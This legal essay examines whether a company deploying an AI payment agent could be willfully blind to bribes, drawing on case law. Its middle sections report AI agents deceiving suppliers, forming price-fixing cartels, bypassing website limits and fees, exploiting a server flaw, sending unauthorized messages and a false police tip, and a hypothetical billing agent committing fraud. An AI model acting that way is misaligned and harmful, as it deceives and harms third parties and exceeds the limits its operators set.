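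The U.S. Supreme Court's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023) is less helpful to such a claim. In 2017, an attacker for the terrorist group ISIS killed 39 people at an Istanbul nightclub, and one victim's family sued Facebook, Twitter and Google. The statute they sued under imposes liability on anyone who aids and abets an act of international terrorism "by knowingly providing substantial assistance". According to the Court's official syllabus, the family had adequately alleged that the companies knew they played some role in ISIS's enterprise. The claim failed because aiding and abetting concerns specific wrongful acts, and nothing tied the companies closely enough to this attack. Their relationship with ISIS was as distant and passive as their relationship with most users.

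Even so, the justices did not always require proof about each act. According to the syllabus, a defendant's part in an illegal enterprise can be so systemic and intentional that the defendant aids every act the enterprise commits. The syllabus also describes a sliding scale, in which weaker evidence of knowledge requires stronger evidence of assistance, and vice versa. A company that pays a corrupt broker 20 times a month gives much more direct help than a website that hosts an account.

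The defendant's general knowledge was even stronger in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cox Communications, Inc., et al. v. Sony Music Entertainment et al* (2026). Over about two years, a company working for the record industry sent the internet provider Cox 163,148 notices identifying connections used for illegal copying. The record companies pointed out that Cox had cut off only 32 subscribers for infringement, but hundreds of thousands for unpaid bills. A jury awarded them $1 billion. In March 2026 all nine justices agreed that Cox was not liable. The majority held that a provider is liable for its users' copyright infringement only if it intended them to infringe, meaning that it encouraged them or sold a service with no other substantial use. Knowing about the infringement and doing too little to stop it is not enough. Ochoa (2026) observes in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability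 in Copyright Law* that the majority seemingly rejected a standard of knowledge plus material contribution that appeals courts had used for more than 50 years.

The majority in *Cox* held that this kind of copyright liability requires intent, so proving knowledge was not enough. It did not find that Cox lacked knowledge. The decision therefore does little to help a defendant charged under a statute that requires only knowledge.

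Justice Sonia Sotomayor's concurrence, which Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson joined, is more relevant to the importer. She accepted that after three notices about a family's connection, Cox would know that someone was substantially certain to use it to infringe again. But Cox would not know who in the household was responsible, or whether a neighbor had the Wi-Fi password. She thought this gap defeated the claim that Cox meant to help.

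Sotomayor relied on *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025), in which the Court had little doubt that gun manufacturers knew some dealers were selling their guns unlawfully. Mexico lost because, among other things, it identified no specific criminal sales and the manufacturers sold through middlemen they did not control. She compared this with an older rule from tort law, under which a person who acts while substantially certain of a result is treated as having intended it. Her example is someone who hands over a gun knowing that the recipient will shoot somebody. Near-certainty can thus establish intent when the recipient is known, but it was not enough in *Smith & Wesson*, where the unlawful dealers were unidentified.

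### When the agent is the firm's own

The defendants in *Tiffany*, *Taamneh* and *Cox* offered a service to the public, and strangers used it to do wrong. The importer's AI agent, by contrast, spends the importer's money on the importer's business, so there is much less reason to require detailed knowledge. In *Taamneh* and *Cox*, the plaintiffs had to connect the defendant with another person's act, and detailed knowledge would have helped them do so. The importer is already connected with its own payments, so the remaining question is what it believed about them.

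The importer also has far more control and far better information than an internet provider. The U.S. Supreme Court stressed in *Cox* that internet providers cannot directly control how people use their connections, and Sotomayor noted that the record companies had shown no way for Cox to learn who was infringing. The importer can stop any payment. It has the log and can ask a broker for the official receipt behind a fee. Answering a question about an invoice takes an honest broker a few minutes, while cutting off a household's internet may punish people who did nothing wrong.

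But the money reaches the inspector through a broker, whom the importer could compare to the middlemen in *Smith & Wesson*. The comparison is fair if the broker acts alone and nothing in the agent's messages hints at the bribe. It is weak if the agent agreed to a surcharge "for the inspector", because the agent then made the corrupt bargain on the importer's behalf and the importer's own records contain it.

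None of these decisions settles the matter. The more persuasive view is that a deployer meets the belief requirement if it thinks its own payments to a particular broker, or to brokers at a particular port, very probably include bribes. A general expectation that something unlawful is happening somewhere in the accounts should not be enough. This conclusion does not automatically carry over to bribery law, because the FCPA has its own wording on "high probability".

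### Evidence that someone believed it

The most useful evidence of belief would come from the firm's own trial of the agent. Suppose the importer tested its agent on 100 customs payments, had an employee check them all, and found two that the broker could not explain. If both were bribes, the measured rate would be 2%. But the sample is small, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.24% to 7%. At 0.24%, a month of 200 payments would have about a 38% chance of including a bribe. The manager could therefore honestly believe that any given month would probably include no bribes, though she could hardly believe that about a whole year.

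The two unexplained payments would matter more than the percentage because they would give her a broker's name and something to ask about. Internal warnings also matter more when they are specific. If an accounts clerk emails a warning that one broker's handling fees have doubled and come in round sums, the email is evidence of what its reader believed about those fees. A memo warning that "AI agents carry compliance risks" is evidence only that its reader knew of a risk.

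Evidence about AI models is less directly relevant. If a broker secretly bribes inspectors, even a perfectly obedient agent will pay the broker's invoice, so the relevant belief is the manager's belief about the broker. A model's record of lying or rule-breaking matters mainly when the agent might propose or accept corrupt terms itself.

Developers publish some of this record in system cards, which describe how a model behaved in testing, and in separate risk reports. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* quotes one such report on Claude Opus 4.6, a model from the AI company Anthropic. In rare instances, the model sent unauthorized emails to complete tasks. It also acquired authentication tokens aggressively during Anthropic's internal pilot use. Anthropic rated the overall risk "very low but not negligible". A manager who read that would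 know that an agent may exceed its authority, but she would have no reason to think that her own firm's agent was probably bribing anyone.

### Agents that run a business

The best-known experiments on how AI agents behave in business come from Andon Labs, a company that tests agents on long commercial tasks. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes its main test, in which an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year of simulated time. The agent manages stock, sets prices, pays daily fees and negotiates with suppliers, some of them adversarial. The headline score is the average of five runs. In the Arena version, agents built on different models compete against each other.

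Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 falsely told a supplier that a competing distributor had quoted a lower price. When it competed in the Arena against GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, neither rival made the first move toward fixing prices, but Fable 5 did. In the company's other business simulations, it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. This difference may be due to chance, since a gap at least that large would appear about one time in ten if both models were equally prone to collude. But even Opus 4.8 formed cartels in a third of its runs.

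Claude Opus 5 later set a record on the test. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) describes how the model invented competitors' quotes and paid customers only $8.54 in refunds across six Arena runs. It also recognized a possible Sherman Act problem, under the main federal antitrust statute, but later moved toward similar coordination. It broke 11 agreements with other agents, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi one. According to Vending Times, Opus 5 also finished with the highest average balance, $11,182.

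The link between misconduct and profit is troubling for a deployer. If a model lies to suppliers when its only goal is to make money, it might also accept a broker's "expediting" surcharge when its only goal is to meet the importer's 48-hour deadline. But this is an inference from one setting to another, and none of these accounts includes a bribe. The models may also have detected that they were in a simulation, as a co-founder of Andon Labs acknowledged to Vending Times.

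Results also vary widely between models. In *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Andon Labs found that Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels, though less than earlier models, and found none of the deceptive or power-seeking conduct it had seen in Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Opus 4.8 also performed worse on the business task. A manager who had read only that post could reasonably think that her agent was unlikely to lie. To prove what the manager believed, a prosecutor would need to know which model the importer used and which results she had seen.

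Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes trials with real money, in which AI agents chose the stock, prices and suppliers for seven physical vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies. The machines made more than $14,000 in sales. A deployer would learn much more about its own payments from a similar trial with its own vendors than from any simulation.

### Anthropic's October 2026 report

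On October 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal use. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* explains that Anthropic attributed most of this to persistence, meaning that Claude worked around restrictions instead of stopping when it could not finish a task as given. One model met an error in a university's analysis tool, found a flaw in the server's code and used it to run the calculations. In two cases, Claude Mythos 5 obtained public data without paying the required fee. Anthropic told another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to stop before the final submission of a form, but the model submitted it several times because it expected another confirmation page.

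The importer should worry about similar behavior. Its agent has a deadline, and sooner or later a shipment will get stuck. An agent that treats the delay as an obstacle to get around may pay whoever offers to remove it. The mistake with the form is a simpler danger, since the same error at a checkout would send money. However, these were selected incidents, with no count of the tasks that went normally, so they can't be used to estimate the chance of a bribe. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that Anthropic said the cases had "minimal real-world impact".

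Misconduct by an AI model can also go unnoticed for weeks. On July 18, Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. Its instructions told it not to create accounts or submit anything destructive but did not explicitly forbid forms, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*. Anthropic discovered the tip 72 days later, on September 28, and the police called the delay unacceptable. The episode partly helps an importer accused of willful blindness. If the model's own developer could miss the tip for that long, a deployer's failure to notice a bribe does not by itself suggest that anyone suspected one.

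### A firm that never read the evidence

If nobody at the importer read the experiments and incident reports, they don't directly prove anything about what the importer believed. They could show that a careful deployer would have known of the danger, which supports negligence, or constructive knowledge under laws that accept it, but not willful blindness. Willful blindness requires that somebody actually held the belief, though whose belief counts as the firm's is a separate problem.

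Ordinary evidence could show that someone had read the material, such as a system card summary that the procurement team wrote for the manager, or a warning in the vendor's contract that she initialed. A jury can also infer belief from circumstances, as it could from Pentalpha's market research. A deployer that boasts of exhaustive research on its AI agent will have trouble claiming later that it missed the developer's published warnings. Still, proof that the manager read the warnings shows only that she knew of the risk they described, which in most cases is a general one.

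A refusal to read is harder to interpret. Avoidance cannot substitute for belief, and people ignore long technical documents for ordinary reasons. If the manager never opens a 200-page system card, that is almost no evidence that she suspected bribery. But the way someone avoids a document can reveal what she expects to find in it. A jury could conclude that the manager already had a good idea of what the broker's invoices would show if she told a colleague to stop forwarding them because "we'd have to do something about them".

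## When not monitoring counts as deliberate avoidance

Suppose the importer's logistics manager believes that the firm's payments to one customs broker very probably include bribes. Under *Global-Tech*, that belief makes her willfully blind only if she also took deliberate action to avoid learning the truth. Switching off the agent's log so that nobody would see the payments would be such an action. If the log was running and she never opened it, a deliberate action is harder to identify. Courts word this requirement differently, and some wordings would cover a mere failure to look.

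### The landlord who did not drive past

Nicholas Janis, a gambler, co-owned a house in a Chicago suburb. In 1982 a bookmaker he knew asked to rent it for a friend, and for about eight months an illegal gambling business used it to take bets by telephone. Prosecutors charged Janis with aiding the business, so they had to prove that he knew how the house was being used. They pointed out that it was just off the road he took to work and that he could easily have driven by.

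The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois and two neighboring states, gave Janis a new trial in *United States v. Giovanetti*. The trial judge had given the jury an "ostrich instruction", which allows jurors to treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge. The appeals court held that this was a mistake because Janis had not deliberately avoided the truth. Posner (1990) wrote for the court that Janis "failed to display curiosity" but did nothing to keep the truth from reaching him. It would have been different if the house had been on his usual route and he had changed that route for fear of what he would see.

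An unread log is like the house on the side street. The manager could read the log any day, and she has not stopped anyone from telling her what it contains.

Posner contrasted Janis with a drug trafficker who stayed away from some deliveries and, at others, pretended to be fussing under the hood of his car. A manager could use an AI agent to avoid knowledge in much the same way. Suppose an accounts clerk starts asking about one broker's fees, and the manager responds by moving only that broker's invoices from the clerk to the agent. Moving the invoices is the act that keeps the manager from learning about the fees. Handing all payments to an agent to save time, by contrast, is not avoidance.

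Posner also accepted that avoidance can be mental. His example was a man who must have believed that some scotch was stolen but resolutely refused to find out for sure. Such a person cuts off his normal curiosity "by an effort of will". Nobody can see an effort of will, so prosecutors have to prove it from the same inaction that carelessness would produce.

Twenty-five years later, in *United States v. Roberto Macias*, Posner (2015) disowned the phrase as folk psychology. Macias, who had once smuggled migrants, moved money to Mexico for a drug cartel. He testified that he thought the money came from smuggling people, and he never asked. The court reversed his conviction for the drug conspiracy because he had taken no step to avoid learning the answer. Replying "I don't want to know" to someone who offered to tell him what the cartel smuggled would have counted as such a step.

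But Posner kept an exception for cases in which a failure to ask is "unnatural" because it avoids a responsibility or violates a duty. Macias only had to move the money, so he had no need to know how the cartel had earned it. The manager can't as easily claim to have had no need to know, since somebody at the importer is supposed to decide whether a broker's invoice should be paid.

### Indifference and the failure to investigate

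Alito rejected "deliberate indifference" but cited with approval the phrase "active indifference to the truth", which comes from the Seventh Circuit's *United States v. Draves* (1997). Read literally, that phrase covers a manager who suspects bribery but doesn't bother to read the log.

Alito's footnote also cites an Eighth Circuit decision that comes even closer to punishing an omission. Antoinette Florez opened a bank account in her own name for her ex-husband, who could not open one himself, although she worried that he would do "something funny" with it. He was running a real estate fraud, and when $115,095.52 from a fictitious mortgage reached the account, she went with him to the bank and withdrew $100,000 in cash. Wollman (2004), in *United States of America v. Antoinette Rose Florez*, upheld her conviction for aiding money laundering. He wrote that ignorance is deliberate if the facts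 put the defendant on notice that crime was "particularly likely" and she "intentionally failed to investigate".

Florez's many actions all helped her ex-husband, but none kept her from learning about the fraud. The importer's manager is in a similar position if she suspects a broker and keeps paying without ever checking on the broker.

*Global-Tech* is consistent with *Florez* only if refusing to investigate can itself be a "deliberate action". The Eighth Circuit appears to think it can. In a drug case decided after *Global-Tech*, it still described willful blindness as a deliberate failure to make further inquiries, but it included the words "intending to remain ignorant". Requiring that intent serves much the same purpose as requiring an outward act, because it distinguishes a person who refuses to check so as not to know from one who never gets around to checking.

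Indifference alone is no longer enough for willful blindness, even when the suspicion is strong. A purposeful refusal to investigate may be enough, though a defendant could fairly reply that Alito asked for "active efforts" and that refusing to investigate is not an active effort.

### Obvious questions that nobody asked

The Seventh Circuit took up the issue again in August 2026, in a decision that LAW.co reproduces as *United States v. Carrie Musselman* (2026). Musselman, a chiropractor in Illinois, had expanded her practice into general medicine and overbilled Medicare, the federal health insurance program mainly for older people. For example, her practice used a billing code meant for surgical implants to charge for a device that staff stuck on a patient's ear. Each device cost at most $500, and Medicare paid an average of $6,500 for it.

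Six employees questioned the code. Musselman told one to stay in his lane and threw away research another had given her. She did ask the manufacturer whether she was committing fraud. It referred her to its own consultant, who told her the code was correct.

The court conceded that the evidence of physical avoidance was thin, but it upheld the ostrich instruction because Musselman had failed to ask natural and obvious questions and, as the owner who oversaw billing, had a heightened obligation to ask them. She could have called Medicare or an independent coding expert. The court concluded that asking "an obviously unreliable source" without trying better ones went beyond recklessness. The importer would make the same mistake if it asked the broker whether the broker's own fees were honest, or asked the AI agent to certify its own payments.

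*Musselman* does not create a general duty to monitor. The trial judge had called the instruction a close call, and the appeals court deferred to him. The judge also told the jurors that they could not find knowledge if Musselman had merely "failed to make an effort to discover the truth". The questions were obvious largely because six employees had raised them. The court distinguished two earlier cases. In one, the defendant had not asked a lawyer whether he could legally buy a gun, and the court thought the law did not expect him to. In the other, a man had made several genuine attempts to confirm someone's age online and had no other way to check.

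### Sorting the design choices

A firm decides how much it learns about its agent's payments mainly through settings and procedures. The following table sorts the common choices by whether they block information from reaching the firm or merely fail to collect it.

| Choice | Effect on what the firm can learn | Likely weight as deliberate avoidance |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidding staff to review payments or report on them | Blocks the people most likely to notice | Heavy. It is the office version of "I don't want to know" |
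| Switching off a log that runs by default | No record of later payments | Heavy if it followed a warning, lighter if it came with a general cut in software costs |
| Reviewing all spending except payments to brokers | Leaves one gap, where the risk is highest | Heavy unless the firm has another reason for the gap |
| Deleting records after a few days | Removes records before anyone is likely to ask for them | Moderate, since there are ordinary reasons for deleting data |
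| Sending alerts to a mailbox nobody reads | Keeps warnings from people, though someone could still find them | Heavy if someone picked the mailbox for that reason, light if its owner left the firm |
| Never building a review process | Keeps nothing away, since the records are there to read | Light without a warning, a duty to ask and a wish to stay ignorant |

Two Seventh Circuit cases support giving weight to a selective gap in monitoring. According to the Illinois State Bar Association's case summary *U.S. v. Pabey* (2011), the defendant avoided looking at receipts that city workers had left in an envelope at a house they were renovating. On earlier renovations, he had paid such workers directly for jobs done in their off hours. The Association's *U.S. v. Tantchev* (2019) describes an experienced shipper who never looked into containers that his customers had packed, some of which held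 stolen cars. The court in *Musselman* added that the shipper had examined shipments more closely in another part of his business. Both men departed from their usual practice, and a firm that checks its agent's hotel and software purchases but not its payments to brokers does something similar.

A few legislatures have written this kind of test into law. Simons cites a Minnesota environmental crimes statute that allows knowledge to be established by evidence that a person "took affirmative steps to shield the person from relevant information." The first five choices in the table could meet that description, but the last could not.

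Switching off a log can be treated as worse than never having one because it requires a decision, and a decision usually has a reason that a prosecutor can look for. The distinction may still seem arbitrary. Suppose one importer disabled default logging and another bought software that came with logging off. They know equally little, and the only difference is a choice that the software vendor made. But if the second importer's emails show that it chose its software because the product kept no records, that importer has also acted to avoid knowledge.

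### Whether a design can itself be willful blindness

The argument that it can has four premises:

1. The manager believes it is highly probable that the agent's payments to a broker include bribes.
2. The way she has set up the agent keeps her from learning whether they do.
3. She chose that design, or decided to keep it, in order not to learn.
4. The agent pays a bribe while she holds the belief and the design chosen for that reason is in place.

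If all four are true, she meets both requirements of *Global-Tech*. The opinion does not limit "deliberate actions" to single acts, so they can include a standing arrangement to avoid seeing something, such as a landlord's detour every morning.

An unread log does not satisfy the second premise, because the manager can still read it. The case is harder if she switches off a log that would not have revealed the bribe. If the broker's invoices mention only a "handling fee", for example, she could argue that switching off the log avoided nothing. *Global-Tech* suggests that this defense would fail. Alito did not require proof that Pentalpha's lawyer would have found the patent if he had known whose fryer the company had copied. Similarly, a manager who switches off a log can be trying to avoid learning of a bribe even if the log would not have revealed it.

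### When the design came first

A real firm is most likely to dispute the fourth premise, because firms usually set up an agent before it pays anyone. Suppose that in January the importer chose to delete records after seven days, and that the manager first suspected the broker on June 1. She can't have chosen the setting to avoid a fact she didn't yet suspect. The argument therefore doesn't cover the 20 bribes paid from January through May, at four a month, whatever she came to believe later.

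For the 28 bribes in the rest of the year, a prosecutor would reply that keeping the setting after June 1 was a new choice. But if every day of inaction counted as a new choice, there would be no difference between an act and an omission. Janis, too, could have turned down the side street on any morning. The reply is convincing when the manager made an identifiable decision. The manager might renew the software contract with the same retention period, reject a colleague's proposal for a monthly review, or raise the agent's spending limit without changing anything else. Each of these would probably leave an email or minutes.

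Automatic deletion is also worse than an unread log. From June on, the importer's own system destroys records that the manager has reason to want, and she could stop it by changing one setting. A court might still call her failure to change it an omission, but unlike an unread log, the deleted invoices may be impossible to recover.

A firm can also arrange its ignorance in advance because it expects trouble. In *Contrived Ignorance*, Luban (1999) describes how criminal defense lawyers preserve deniability by not asking clients whether they did it, asking narrow questions about the evidence instead, and cutting off clients who seem eager to confess. The lawyers plan this before they meet the client. An organization can do the same on a larger scale through its reporting lines and software settings, which can stay in place after the people who designed them leave. If the manager leaves out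 the purpose field because she expects brokers at a port to pay bribes, having made that choice early does not help her, provided she still expects bribes when the payments begin.

*Contrived ignorance* (Luban, 2009) describes the opposite case, in which clients arranged their lawyers' ignorance. Two businessmen used forged leases to inflate the value of their company's contracts, and an unsuspecting law firm closed hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of fraudulent loans for them. Similarly, a broker who disguises a bribe as a handling fee deceives an importer that suspects nothing.

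### Whether the reason matters

Border agents stopped Carmen Heredia as she drove her aunt's car from Nogales to Tucson, and found 349.2 pounds of marijuana in the trunk. She admitted that she had suspected drugs, but testified that by the time she did, she had passed the last exit before the checkpoint and could not safely pull over. Some earlier Ninth Circuit decisions had required proof that a defendant stayed ignorant in order to have a defense if caught, and Heredia argued that this requirement protected people like her.

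In *United States v. Heredia*, Kozinski (2007), writing for ten of the fifteen judges, rejected a motive requirement. He wrote that a person's reason for not taking the last step has no bearing on whether she already has enough information to count as knowing. He thought the word "deliberately" protected defendants well enough, because a decision forced by danger, coercion or a lack of meaningful choice is not deliberate. The Ninth Circuit's current model instruction contains no motive requirement, but the Eighth, Tenth and Eleventh Circuits had adopted one when *Heredia* was decided.

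Judge Andrew Kleinfeld agreed that Heredia's conviction should stand, but he thought Kozinski's reasoning would make ordinary businesses guilty of felonies. FedEx, for example, can be fairly sure that it sometimes carries drugs, but it doesn't open every package because that would take time, cost money and offend customers, none of which amounts to danger or coercion. Kozinski answered that a tiny percentage of bad packages does not create a high probability that any particular package contains drugs, though one leaking white powder would be different. Four dissenting judges objected that the majority had created a duty to investigate not found in the drug statute.

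Kozinski's answer protects a deployer that expects some wrongdoing among thousands of payments, but not the manager once she suspects a particular broker, because that broker is like the leaking package. If she then skips the review only to save time, Kleinfeld would not call her willfully blind, while Kozinski's reasoning suggests that she is.

The wording of *Global-Tech* supports a position between the two. Alito required deliberate actions "to avoid learning" the fact, which most naturally means that the defendant acted in order not to learn it. He did not require that the defendant also want a legal defense, although he inferred that Pentalpha's president wanted one. On this reading, a manager who disables the log because learning of bribery would force her to find another broker is willfully blind, even if she never thinks about prosecutors. A manager who disables it only to cut the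 software bill is not willfully blind, because her ignorance is a side effect, but she is reckless if she suspected bribery and went ahead.

Much then depends on whether cost was the importer's real reason for not monitoring. Storage costs are a weak justification, since even at 10 kilobytes per record, 4,000 payments take up about 40 megabytes a month. Reviewing the 200 payments to intermediaries is a real expense because it takes about 17 hours. But if those payments average $1,400, the importer would be choosing not to spend 17 hours checking $280,000 in payments.

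Privacy is a better reason for deleting invoices early or restricting who may read them. It seldom explains why nobody may read them, since the firm could give access to one reviewer. A firm that is sincerely concerned about privacy also tends to apply its rules generally, so a rule that covers only the brokers' records, or that first appears a week after a clerk complains about them, looks like a pretext.

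Hellman (2009), in *Willfully Blind for Good Reason*, would judge the decision to stay ignorant by whether it was justified rather than by its motive. Hellman argues that a defense lawyer who suspects a client of perjury and a pain doctor who suspects a patient of lying about her pain may both stay ignorant on purpose without blame, while the typical drug courier may not.

A justification test can give a different answer from a test of motive. A manager who skips the review out of habitual thrift has no wish to stay ignorant, but her decision is hard to justify if she suspects a crime that a few hours' work might uncover. The lawyer and the doctor have an excuse because they serve people who need to be able to trust them. The importer has no such excuse, since an honest broker loses little by producing a receipt. Kennedy cited Hellman when he doubted that willful blindness is always as bad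 as knowledge, but the majority in *Global-Tech* did not add a justification test. In practice, a good justification would mainly help a firm show that ignorance was not its aim.

### Measuring blindness by the cost of finding out

Perrier (2025), in *Operationalising Extended Cognition*, proposes a number for how easily a firm could have established a fact. For each procedure the firm could use to find out, such as a search of its payment records followed by a human check, the score is:

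score = (1 − ε) / (1 + T/τ*)

Here T is the resources the procedure is expected to use, usually time, and τ* is a reference time that depends on the context. The total error, ε, combines the chances that the search fails (r), that an AI model's output misstates what the search found (g), and that the final check goes wrong (v). If these errors are independent, ε = 1 − (1 − r)(1 − g)(1 − v). The firm's score for the fact is the highest score among its available procedures. It approaches 1 when the firm could have had a reliable answer almost at once.

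Perrier sees evidence of willful blindness when a firm is aware of a high probability that something is wrong, has a procedure that scores close to 1, and deliberately does not run it. In one of his examples, a regulator warns a financial firm about transaction patterns that suggest sanctions evasion. A query could find them in seconds, but a senior manager tells the compliance team to run no new screens until the next scheduled audit.

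That manager probably is willfully blind, mainly because he had a specific warning and gave an order that stopped people from looking. The formula for the score doesn't include what anyone believed or why they acted. Perrier uses the same score, with a threshold for reasonableness, to identify constructive knowledge, which the law can attribute to a firm that suspected nothing. A high score therefore can't distinguish a firm that deliberately avoided the truth from one that never thought to look.

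The result also depends heavily on the reference time, τ*. Suppose the importer's 17-hour review gives the wrong answer one time in five. The review scores about 0.72 if τ* is a working month of 160 hours, but about 0.04 if τ* is one hour. Perrier leaves testing the legal thresholds to future research, so a court would have to choose both the reference time and the passing score. He also writes that the procedure should be very quick "and/or" very reliable, but the "or" can't be right, because an instant search that is wrong half the time scores no more than 0.5.

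A more serious problem is that a firm can lower its score by destroying its records. Once the importer deletes the log, the easy search is no longer possible, and the best remaining procedure may be slow and unreliable. Perrier counts disabling a search index or filtering out alerts as willful blindness, but both would lower a score calculated afterward. It would be better to calculate the score before and after the change and require the firm to explain a sharp drop.

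Perrier's simulation compares two invented firms searching an artificial archive of 62 documents, one by keyword and the other with semantic search and a language model. He designed it to produce clearly different outcomes, so it illustrates the formula without testing it and does not resolve the difficulties above.

The time and money it would have taken to find out are still useful evidence about motive. A manager's claim that monitoring was too expensive is plausible if it would have taken an outside investigator three months. But if a two-minute search would have listed every payment to the broker she suspected, and she told her staff not to run it, a jury would have good reason to think she was not trying to save money.

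## Whose beliefs and choices count as the firm's

A prosecutor who accuses the importer of willful blindness needs a rule for treating its employees' beliefs and choices as the importer's, because the company itself cannot suspect a bribe or decide not to look for one. American courts mainly use *respondeat superior*, Latin for "let the master answer", which makes a company responsible for what an employee does within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. Nyquist, Bronstein and Woldemichael (2026) explain in *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics* that in a criminal case the government must prove that at least one employee satisfied every element of the offense, including the mental state.

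The employee need not be senior. If the logistics manager believes that the payments to a broker very probably include bribes, and switches off the log to avoid finding out, her willful blindness is also the importer's. She acted for the importer's benefit, since the bribes got its goods through customs, and the directors' ignorance makes no difference. The fact that software sent the money is little defense, because the AI agent was her instrument. The method fails when no employee has a guilty state of mind to attribute to the firm.

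### The hospital's billing agent

Peterson and Nolette (2025), in *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter*, imagine a hospital in financial trouble. ("Scienter" is a legal term for a guilty state of mind.) To cut costs, the hospital has an AI agent assign billing codes to treatments and send the invoices to the federal government. The hospital instructs it to maximize receipts and avoid breaking the law. After several months, the agent determines that the hospital will not survive unless receipts rise, and it starts assigning inaccurate codes that inflate the bills. This is health care fraud, which carries up to ten years in prison for anyone who commits it "knowingly and willfully".

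Peterson and Nolette conclude that no human at the hospital had the intent the crime requires. Employees who failed to catch the false codes were at worst negligent, which is not enough for this crime. The hospital cannot be guilty through them, because corporate guilt depends on the wrongful intent of specific employees. The intent cannot be the agent's either, because the law does not treat software as having any. Even if a court did treat the agent as having intent, Peterson and Nolette doubt that anyone could establish what it intended, because its decision process is mostly opaque.

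A human billing clerk who did the same thing would have known that the codes were false, and the hospital could have been guilty through the clerk. Mihailis Diamantis, a law professor at the University of Iowa, warned in *The Extended Corporate Mind* (2020) that unless the law adapts, companies will become increasingly immune to liability as automated systems take over their decisions. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) calls this problem the "responsibility gap", a term Andreas Matthias coined in 2004 for harms that machines cause and nobody is held responsible for.

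The gap is narrower than the example suggests, because Peterson and Nolette assume that nobody at the hospital suspected anything. An agent that inflates bills enough to rescue a failing hospital will probably leave traces in the monthly figures. If the billing director saw revenue per patient jump with no change in treatments, guessed the reason and told her staff not to audit the codes, she would be willfully blind, and so would the hospital. The gap protects firms whose employees are careless or honestly ignorant.

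Just Security recounts an early case of harm by an automated system, in which a self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company, but they charged the backup driver, whose job was to watch the car and who had been distracted by a streaming device. The importer never gave anyone the job of watching its agent's payments, so it has no equivalent of the backup driver. That might, perversely, help the importer under *respondeat superior*.

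### An engineer who suspects and a finance chief who cuts

Sometimes a firm's employees collectively meet all the requirements of *Global-Tech*, though no single employee does. Suppose the importer had bought software to review its agent's payments. In May, the engineer who maintains the agent notices that one broker keeps receiving round sums for "expedited handling". He thinks they are very probably bribes, but payments are not his job and he tells nobody. In June, the finance chief, who has heard nothing about the broker, cancels the review software to save money.

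The engineer had the belief but did nothing to avoid learning the truth, and the finance chief cut off a source of information without suspecting anything. *Respondeat superior* applies to each employee separately, so the importer is not willfully blind.

This holds only if the engineer suspects the bribe but does not know about it. If he has read a message in which the broker asks for money "for the inspector", he knows, and a court could attribute his knowledge to the importer without relying on the finance chief. He would also risk prosecution himself if he kept the agent running. A sensible prosecutor would therefore find out what the engineer saw before trying to combine his state of mind with anyone else's.

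### Bank of New England

Under the collective knowledge doctrine, some courts combine what a firm's employees know and treat it as the firm's knowledge. The leading decision is *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A.* (1987), from the First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston. Banks had to report cash transactions of more than $10,000. On 31 occasions in 1983 and 1984, a customer named James McDonough handed a single teller two to four checks, each for less than $10,000, and left with more than $10,000 in cash. The bank reported none of these withdrawals until 1985, after it received a grand jury subpoena.

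The trial judge told the jurors that the bank's knowledge was "the totality of what all of the employees know" within the scope of their jobs. So if one employee knew one part of the reporting requirement, and two others knew the rest, the bank knew all of it. The bank objected that this invited the jury to convict it for having a poor communications network. The appeals court replied that the instruction was necessary because large companies divide knowledge among their employees. The jury had convicted the bank on 31 counts but acquitted McDonough and two former head tellers.

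The decision is less useful for the engineer and the finance chief than its reputation suggests. The offense required willfulness as well as knowledge, and the judge did not let the jury find willfulness by adding up what employees knew. The jurors had to find either that one employee had willfully failed to file a report or that the bank had shown "flagrant organizational indifference". As evidence of the first, a former teller testified that Patricia Murphy, a head teller, knew that McDonough's withdrawals were reportable and once chose not to file because he was "a good customer".

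According to the opinion, a single teller handled each set of checks, and the head tellers knew about both the withdrawals and the bank's filing obligations, so the prosecution had little need to combine what different employees knew. *Functional Corporate Knowledge* (Diamantis, 2019) describes the case differently, saying that separate tellers cashed the checks and another employee knew the reporting rule.

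The instruction on organizational indifference is closer to the importer's problem. The judge told the jurors to consider what the bank had done to inform its employees of the law, check their compliance and respond to information it received, so a failure to monitor counted directly as evidence of the bank's state of mind. But the bank had a legal duty to file reports, and the appeals court relied on precedents that define willfulness under regulatory statutes as disregard of the statute and indifference to its requirements. Nyquist and colleagues find the same features in earlier cases about transport companies, and think these features limit how far the reasoning extends. Bribery laws forbid an act rather than requiring a report, and since *Global-Tech*, deliberate indifference has not been enough for willful blindness.

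### The courts that refuse to add up

The D.C. Circuit (2010), a federal appeals court, rejected collective knowledge in a case against SAIC, a government contractor. SAIC advised the Nuclear Regulatory Commission on recycling radioactive material and certified that it had no conflicts of interest, but it had relationships with companies involved in such recycling. The trial judge had told the jury to pool the knowledge of all SAIC's employees. The verdict under the False Claims Act, which penalizes those who knowingly submit false claims to the government, had come to about $6.5 million in tripled damages and penalties.

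The appeals court threw out that verdict. Under the instruction, the jury could have found that SAIC acted knowingly even if no individual knew about both the contract and the relationships, and even if the company had taken reasonable steps to look for conflicts. The judges thought this would punish a communication failure as though it were fraud. They quoted an earlier appeals court's warning against piecing together "scraps of 'innocent' knowledge".

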